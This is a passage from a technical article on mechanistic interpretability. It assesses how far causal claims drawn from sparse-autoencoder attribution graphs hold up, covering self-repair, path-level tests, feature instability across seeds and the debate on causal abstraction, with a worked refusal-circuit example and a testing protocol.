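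The cause is that a small change in the model's activation can produce a large change in a TopK SAE's reconstruction. In the earlier example, an intervention lifted a feature's score from 0.98 to 1.03, past the lowest score kept. That feature's value then rises from 0 to 1.03, and the feature it displaces drops from 1.00 to 0. If their output directions are at right angles, the reconstruction moves by about 1.4, although the model's own activation may have moved by only 0.05. The reconstruction error must therefore change by almost as much in the opposite direction. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so it left out this correction.

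When a neighbour switches on after an intervention, the model may not be doing anything new. In the verb task, the features that switched on accounted for only 8 per cent of the intervention's effect on the output.

Most of this problem comes from the TopK rule. For a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075, and recalculating which features were on reduced it to 0.022. Smaller interventions also lower the error. When Li reduced a feature by a tenth instead of removing it, both graphs had errors below 0.02 on the main TopK pair. Removing all 16 active features at once gave the corrected graph an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the ordinary graph's 0.631.

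Adding a second step made the predictions much worse. Li predicted the features at a middle layer, turned them back into an activation, and used that to predict the features one layer later. The error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the corrected one, so the corrected prediction was about as good as no prediction. Carrying the change through both layers in the residual stream, without converting it into features in between, gave an error of only 0.053. The model's response was therefore quite predictable, and the conversion to features lost the information needed to predict it. A researcher who chains SAE features across layers to explore a deeper neighbourhood should compare the resulting prediction with one that stays in the residual stream.

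### When other components make up for the change

An intervention can also have less effect than expected because the rest of the model compensates. In experiments described in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing a whole attention layer caused a later attention layer to have a much larger effect on the output, which partly made up for the loss. The other attention layers hardly changed. The effect appeared even in models trained without randomly switching parts off, a method that could teach a network to keep backups.

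Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token, replaced the head's output with its output from an unrelated text, and recorded how far the score fell. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the model has recovered 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some recovery, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

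Possibly 30 per cent of the recovery came from normalisation. Before computing the output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A head that supports the correct token often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and the division then scales up everything else. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head scales the rest up by 2 per cent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has reacted. An attribution graph with frozen normalising factors can't predict this effect.

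The choice of replacement value also matters here, because zero can disturb the model more than a realistic value. In Pythia-160M, setting one head's output to zero changed the normalisation in the compensating direction on all of the tokens where the head contributed most. Replacing it with the head's output from another text did so on 91 per cent of those tokens.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, and that the compensation is already present before any component is removed. Suppose one component adds 3 to a score and a second, which responds to the first, subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Removing the first would leave −1 if the second stayed the same, but the second also falls to zero because it has nothing to respond to. The score therefore falls by 2 instead of 3, and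 the second component appears to have repaired a third of the damage, although it has only stopped subtracting. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

To test this, they gave four language models pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single fact. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for about half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed the values of these neurons in steps, from normal to what they would be on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of other units at each step. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a loss would stay flat and then rise, whereas that of a counterweight should change in a straight line.

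Of 81 units that the main neurons could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, with 52 opposing the main neurons and 16 reinforcing them. Lines fitted to three stages predicted two further stages well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 in the four models. The response levelled off beyond the natural range of values, which is another reason to be careful with strengths like −5.

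This is good evidence for counterweights on this task, but it doesn't show that they explain self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output directions involve words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to those units. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for attention heads on general text. The units were also neurons and similar directions in the weights, not learned features.

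A counterweight is active in the normal run, so it can appear in the graph as a negative connection before any experiment, provided the tool keeps the signs. A backup that becomes active only after an ablation is missing from the graph. If suppressing the centre feature barely changes the output, someone exploring the neighbourhood should first check that feature's negative connections, then look for features that were inactive in the original run.

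### Whether one feature is necessary

If redundancy and compensation are common, removing a single feature may rarely matter. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They used features that respond to one word and its variants, because it is clear what such a feature should affect. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for that word. For comparison, they removed other randomly chosen features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

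The main experiments covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of these layers, removing single-word features lowered the score for the word significantly more than removing the random features did. The typical effect was small, however. Features for content nouns made up about half of the sample, and removing one lowered the score by 0.063 on average. Only 13 per cent of these removals changed the score by more than 0.1. For number features, the average fall was 0.522, and 58 per cent of removals changed the score by more than 0.1. "Necessary" here therefore means that removing the feature lowers the score more than removing a comparable random one, though usually not by much.

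The effects also depended on the layer. Removing a late feature damaged the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing an early one in Gemma-2-2B, but only about three to four times as much in Gemma-3-1B. In both models, removing an early feature disrupted the following layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing a late one. A researcher who tests an early centre feature only by its effect on the output could easily conclude that it does nothing.

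Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word could still be read from the same layer after removing the feature. The word stayed close to its original rank for 91 per cent of features with one set of SAEs for Gemma-3-1B, and for 68 per cent with another. Later layers can't have compensated, because the measurement comes before they act. The difference must come from how each SAE divides up the information, or from which features the researchers chose in each. Either way, a failed test with one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, and the test is worth repeating with another SAE.

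### Testing a whole path

Even when each link in a chain passes its own test, the first feature may not affect the last. Changing A might change B, and a larger change in B might change C, but the change that A produces in B may be too small to push C across its threshold. Ordinary tests can also combine the effects of several paths. For example, removing the pathogen feature affects the harmful-request feature both directly and through the scientific-writing feature, and the test measures only the total effect.

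Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, describe a way to remove one path and leave the others alone. For a path from A through B to C, it calculates the change in each component's output in turn:

$$\Delta_A = -f_A(x_A), \qquad \Delta_B = f_B(x_B + \Delta_A) - f_B(x_B), \qquad \Delta_C = f_C(x_C + \Delta_B) - f_C(x_C)$$

Here $x$ is a component's original input and $f$ is what the component computes from it. Each component receives its original input, altered only by the change that arrives along the path.

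The same procedure could test a path of features. The scientific-writing feature has an input of 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from the pathogen feature. Removing only that part leaves 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the scientific-writing feature switches off and its activation falls by 1.0. Its weight on the harmful-request feature is −0.5, so the harmful-request feature's input rises by 0.5, from 1.8 to 2.3. The pathogen feature's direct contribution of 1.6 to that input doesn't change. The path's score in the attribution graph is −0.4, but the test gives −0.5 because the graph doesn't account for the scientific-writing feature switching off.

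Brunello and colleagues applied the method to attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. It found 97.5 per cent of the components in a circuit that earlier researchers worked out by hand, but only 47.6 per cent of the connections. On a public benchmark for the same task, a version that replaced each path's signal with the one from a contrasting prompt scored 2.24, while a version that removed the signal scored 0.72 and random selection scored 0.25. The benchmark uses contrasting prompts, which favours the first version. On a larger model, Qwen-2.5, the first version scored 0.35 and random selection scored 0.28. Brunello and colleagues think their search covered too few of the possible paths in that model.

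Another path-level experiment shows why the choice of comparison matters. In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first cut GPT-2 Small down to the connections it needed to keep its original next token. They then looked for paths that appeared on prompts requiring a particular skill, such as repeating a pattern from earlier in the text, but not on altered prompts that didn't require it. The model gave its original answer in at most 8 per cent of cases with these paths removed, compared with 18 to 30 per cent when 500 random paths, roughly the same number, were removed instead.

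The skill paths therefore matter more than random ones. But removing the paths for one skill did just as much harm on prompts for the other skills. Chen and colleagues argue that complex skills build on simple ones, which would explain some of the overlap. The model might also need these paths for almost any answer. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs prompts on which removing the paths should make no difference.

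### A short test protocol

A researcher who wants to test a chain such as pathogen names → harmful request → apology could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the prediction first.** Name the features that should rise or fall, including at least one that is two steps away, and a few active features that should stay the same.
2. **Use new prompts.** Build the neighbourhood on one set of prompts and test it on others where the source feature fires. Add some prompts on which removing it shouldn't matter, such as refusals that have nothing to do with pathogens.
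3. **Start with small changes.** Reduce the feature by a tenth, then by half, then to zero, and go to negative values only if necessary. Where possible, also replace its value with the one from a similar harmless prompt.
4. **Run random controls.** Pick 20 other features from the same layer and token position with similar activations, and change each of them at the same strengths. If the source feature were no different from the controls, it would have the largest effect of all 21 only about 5 per cent of the time.
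5. **Treat the controls the same way.** Choose the range of patched layers in advance. If several ranges are tried for the source feature, try them all for each control and compare the largest effects.
6. **Test the middle of the chain.** Suppress the pathogen feature again while holding the harmful-request feature at its original value. If the chain is right, most of the effect on the apology feature should disappear.
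7. **Let attention change.** Repeat the main test without freezing the attention patterns. If the result is very different, the chain leaves out something important about where the model attends.
8. **Report the failures.** Give the results for every prompt and strength, and for the later features as well as the output. If the apology feature falls as predicted and the model still refuses, the link may be real while another route produces the refusal.

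## What causal claims a neighbourhood supports

Even if the arrow from the pathogen feature to the harmful-request feature has passed its tests, a reader could take it to mean at least five things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| What a reader may take the arrow to mean | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The pathogen feature contributed 1.6 to the harmful-request feature's input on this prompt | The attribution itself, which is exact in the local replacement model |
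| Without the pathogen feature, the harmful-request feature would have been less active | Removing the pathogen feature in the original model and letting everything after it respond |
| The same holds on other prompts | Removals on prompts that played no part in building the view |
| The connection matters to what the model does | A change in the model's answers when a researcher blocks this connection, and a smaller change when she blocks comparable ones |
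| The original network works this way, and not only its replacement | Interventions at several points along the chain in the original network, with results that rival explanations would not predict |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. For example, removing the pathogen feature might weaken the harmful-request feature on every prompt without changing any answer, because other features also cause the model to refuse. Words such as "drives" and "triggers" don't distinguish between these claims, so a researcher who uses them should say which claim she has tested.

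### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a feature A on a feature T is the change in T's input when a researcher removes A and holds every other feature at its original value. The total effect is the change when the features between A and T can respond. If M stands for those features, then T's input depends on both A and M, and M depends on A:

$$\text{direct} = h_T(a, M(a)) - h_T(0, M(a))$$

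$$\text{total} = h_T(a, M(a)) - h_T(0, M(0))$$

Here $a$ is A's activation on the prompt, and $M(a)$ is the activation of the features in between when A has that value. An attribution estimates the direct effect, with attention patterns frozen. Removing A and rerunning the whole model measures the total effect.

A feature's direct effect can be very different from its total effect. Suppose A adds 2 to T's input and also switches on M, which subtracts 2, while T gets 3 from elsewhere. With A present, T's input is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. If the researcher removes A, M switches off too and the input is still 3, so A's total effect is 0. If the researcher removes A but keeps M on, the input falls to 1, so A's direct effect is 2.

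A depth-one view that omits M shows A as a strong cause of T. If the view includes M but not the line from A to M, M's −2 effect on T looks unrelated to A. Depth two adds that line, and the signed path scores then sum to 2 − 2 = 0, the correct total effect of A on T.

Unsigned influence scores get this case wrong at any depth. The absolute contributions to T add up to 7. A supplies 2/7 of that directly and another 2/7 through M, so its influence is 0.57, compared with 0.43 for everything else combined. A therefore ranks first, even though removing it doesn't change T.

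The arrow from A to T is still correct. A contributes 2 to T's input, and on a prompt where something else kept M off, that input would be 5 with A and 3 without it. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found work similarly, but they cancelled only part of the effect.

### A backup feature and a common cause

A backup feature also makes the total effect smaller than the direct one. Suppose T's input is 3, with 2 from A and 1 from elsewhere. The backup feature, B, receives 1.5 from another source and −2 from A, so it is inactive. When the researcher removes A, B's activation rises to 1.5. If B's weight on T is 1, T's input falls only to 2.5.

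A's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0.5. Signed path scores can't correct for this as they did for M, because B had no activation to trace. Removing B alone changes nothing, so the effects of the two single removals add up to 0.5, but removing A and B together lowers T's input by 2, to 1. A researcher who suspects a backup can repeat the removal while holding at zero any features that the first removal activated.

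Conversely, a common cause can make two features look strongly connected when one barely affects the other. Suppose a feature C lies outside the view and feeds both A and T. A's activation is always twice C's, and T's input is three times C's activation plus a tenth of A's.

| C (outside the view) | A | T's input | T's input with A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
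| 2 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Removing A lowers T's input only from 6.4 to 6.0. Someone who only watched the two features across prompts would expect it to drop to 0, because each extra unit of A goes with an extra 1.6 in T. Rewording the prompt doesn't isolate A's effect on T either, because replacing "anthrax" with "parsley" may switch off C, A and T together.

A's attribution here is only its own 0.4, and the other 6.0 appears as untraced input. This protection against crediting A with C's effects depends on the dictionary having a feature for C. If C has no feature of its own and always occurs with A, training may fit C's effects into A's output vector, because this makes the reconstruction more accurate. A would then contribute most of T's input in the replacement model, but not in the original. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the two models' responses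 to a change agree.

### Effects that hold across prompts for the wrong reason

An effect can hold on many prompts without involving the information a researcher thinks it does. Yavuz (2026) gives an example in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, where Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. For each question, Yavuz picked twelve neurons by their effect on the margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong letters.

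Setting the twelve neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up to almost exactly their combined effect. Neurons chosen on these questions also cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this group appears to help the model recall capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other questions about capitals, and the margin didn't change. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model needed this almost constant signal to answer, but there was no evidence that the signal was specific to Paris. Zeroing a neuron removes both its constant part and whatever varies with the question, so zeroing alone can't show which part the answer depends on.

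Sparse features are off most of the time, so this should be a smaller problem for them than for neurons. But some features fire on a large share of tokens, like the "user is asking a question" feature in the earlier example. If the centre feature has such a neighbour, the researcher should replace the neighbour's value with its value on a similar prompt that has different content, and check whether the effect remains.

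A model may also handle different prompts in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of the same task can share few connections and reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on each other's examples. It also describes a circuit that combines the mechanisms of separate tasks and is about as faithful as the circuits found for each task. A neighbourhood averaged over many prompts could combine two mechanisms that never operate together and still score well overall.

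The size of a circuit's units also affects whether the circuit is consistent across a task's examples and specific to that task. In five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, since most tasks used largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but varied across its examples. The paper's preliminary evidence suggests that circuits made of features don't have both properties either. A connection found on one prompt therefore supports a claim only about that prompt until someone has tested it on others.

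### Other dictionaries, other neighbours

All of these claims also depend on the features, which can vary with the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets those numbers. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

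Two dictionaries can be equally accurate and still give a feature T different neighbours. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 1) and T's input is the sum of the two entries, 4. One dictionary has features that write (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations 3 and 1. The other has features that write (1, 1) and (1, −1), with activations 2 and 1. Both reconstruct (3, 1) exactly with two active features.

| Dictionary | Feature's output vector | Activation | Contribution to T |
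|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| First | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Second | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

With the first dictionary, T has two upstream neighbours, and with the second it has one. Experiments won't show that either count is wrong, because removing the (1, 0) feature lowers T's input by 3 and removing the (1, 1) feature lowers it by 4, each as its own dictionary predicts.

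Training usually reduces this freedom, because it favours dictionaries that need few features at a time. If the stream often held (3, 0) or (0, 1), the first dictionary would need one feature and the second would need two. The ambiguity is harder to remove when many concepts share a few dimensions and seldom appear alone.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this happens. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 30 per cent from Llama, because the model, dictionary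 size and counting method all differ.

The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a number of stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. A centre feature with a large effect is therefore more likely to be stable, though this isn't guaranteed.

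Although the unstable features rarely matched individually across seeds, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. The researchers reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. So when a feature fails to reappear, the model may still represent that information, and the SAE may just have divided it differently.

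More training data didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. An older type of SAE had under 1 per cent unstable features, but it explained only 83 to 86 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main SAEs.

A feature can have a plausible label even when the network has learned nothing. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores for automatic explanations, although very few of their features were stable.

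Li tested how well the connections carry over from one seed to another, using SAEs on adjacent layers of Pythia-70M. Matching each feature with a single counterpart reconstructed the full graph of connections with a score of only 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other seed raised the score to 0.57. For the connections among one seed's active features, the combinations scored 0.85, but only 0.47 when they could use only the features active in the other seed. Most of that drop came from excluding features just below the TopK cut-off.

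Much of the structure in a neighbourhood can therefore carry over to a dictionary trained with a new seed, even if the individual features don't. A claim such as "information about pathogens raises the harmful-request feature" is more likely to hold in the new dictionary than a claim about one numbered feature. A researcher can test such a claim by training a second dictionary, finding the features that best cover the same directions, and checking whether they have similar effects as a group. These results come from SAEs, mostly with TopK rules, so the shares may differ for transcoders.

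### Whether there is only one explanation

Even when the units are fixed, several explanations can fit a network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

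They also worked in the other direction, writing down two different algorithms for XOR and then searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, including under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity.

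These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. It reports circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. The paper leaves open whether circuits made of features behave the same way.

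Yavuz found a similar result with two-step questions. Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To find out how many neurons such a change needs, Yavuz tested three smaller models on questions of the same kind. For each question, he chose twelve neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". He repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the twelve.

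Copying the values of all twelve neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying those of twelve random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28, two groups with no neuron in common could each produce the switch. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is general disruption.

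This problem affects a neighbourhood less in one respect. Once the dictionary and the prompt are fixed, arithmetic determines a single set of attributions into a feature. Researchers still choose the dictionary, and later choose which chain to pick out and how to explain what it computes. Two chains that each look sufficient may also both be operating, in which case it would be a mistake to present either one as the whole mechanism.

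### The debate on causal abstraction

Some researchers want a stricter definition of what it means for a network to work in a certain way. Under causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if there is a mapping between their states that also holds under interventions:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm.

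For the refusal example, the algorithm might be "refuse if the topic is dangerous and the user wants instructions". A researcher would find the part of the network that represents "dangerous topic", replace its state with the one from a harmless prompt, and check that the model stops refusing. She would repeat the test for "wants instructions" and for combinations of the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this kind of match between algorithm and network is a good account of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation.

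The main objection is that the definition puts no limit on the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different pattern of activity in the network, the mapping can identify the input from that pattern and compute the algorithm's states itself. They found perfect matches for randomly initialised language models on the task of naming the right person in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Those models can't do the task, so the match shows only how flexible the mapping is.

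One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. Sutter and colleagues agree that this blocks their result, but point out that it assumes networks encode concepts linearly, which may not always be true. Feature-centred views already make this assumption, because they treat each feature as a direction. They avoid the problem of unrestricted mappings, but may miss or split concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

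Geiger and colleagues connect the issue to an older philosophical debate about which mappings should count, and argue that looking at generalisation and prediction is the best way to make progress. On this approach, a mapping would have little value if it only fit the cases used to build it, and much more if it predicted the effects of new interventions on new prompts. This standard is also practical for judging a neighbourhood.

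*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) raises a different objection, that causal abstraction is a yes-or-no definition and can't express that an explanation is partly right. Nearly every neighbourhood would fail an exact test, because the tool leaves out weak connections and the dictionary leaves errors. It is more useful to ask how large the errors are and whether they change the conclusion.

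Researchers can also decide that they don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. They compare it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Such an explanation would be enough for someone who wants to change when a model refuses, but not for someone who claims to have found the reason it refuses, because a rival explanation might give a different reason.

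### The view as a source of hypotheses

A neighbourhood is best defended as a way to choose which connections to test. It doesn't have to be a correct causal account, but the connections it suggests have to pass their tests more often than the ones a researcher would otherwise have tried.

Suppose removing a random earlier feature noticeably changes T in 2 per cent of cases, while removing a feature that the view connects to T does so in 30 per cent. A researcher who uses the view then needs an average of three or four tests to find a feature that affects T, instead of about 50. Such a view would describe the network poorly, since most of its arrows fail the test, but it would be very useful for choosing experiments.

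There is some evidence for an improvement of this kind. In the experiments by Ameisen and colleagues described earlier, a feature's influence in the graph predicted its effect better than its activation did. Activation is a fair baseline because ranking features by it takes almost no compute.

Li compared several ways to predict which features in the next layer would switch on after an intervention, giving each method the correct number of features to pick. The corrected graph from the last section was right for 85 per cent of its picks on one pair of SAEs, compared with 43 per cent for the simpler method of choosing the features closest to the cut-off. Choosing the features with the largest rise in score predicted by the same graph almost never worked, so a graph's strongest connections can be useless for predicting which features will switch on.

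Yavuz's comparison of 28 successes against none looks even better, partly because he selected half of the twelve neurons for their directly measured effects. The nine blind guesses by Dunefsky and colleagues show that connections can reveal what a feature responds to, but without a comparison group, we don't know how many guesses would have succeeded with other information.

A convincing test would give two groups of researchers the same features and the same amount of time. One group would have the neighbourhoods, and the other would have only the top examples and a list of active features. Both groups would write down their predictions before someone else ran the experiments. The count of correct predictions should exclude direct links tested with frozen attention, which pass almost automatically. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this.

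A higher success rate also doesn't measure how many causes the view misses. A researcher could confirm many arrows while the real explanation lay in an inactive feature that the view didn't show. To estimate how many causes are missing, she could take an exhaustive experiment, like the one on single-cell data that switched off 4,065 features one at a time, build neighbourhoods in the same model, and count how many of the measured effects they include.
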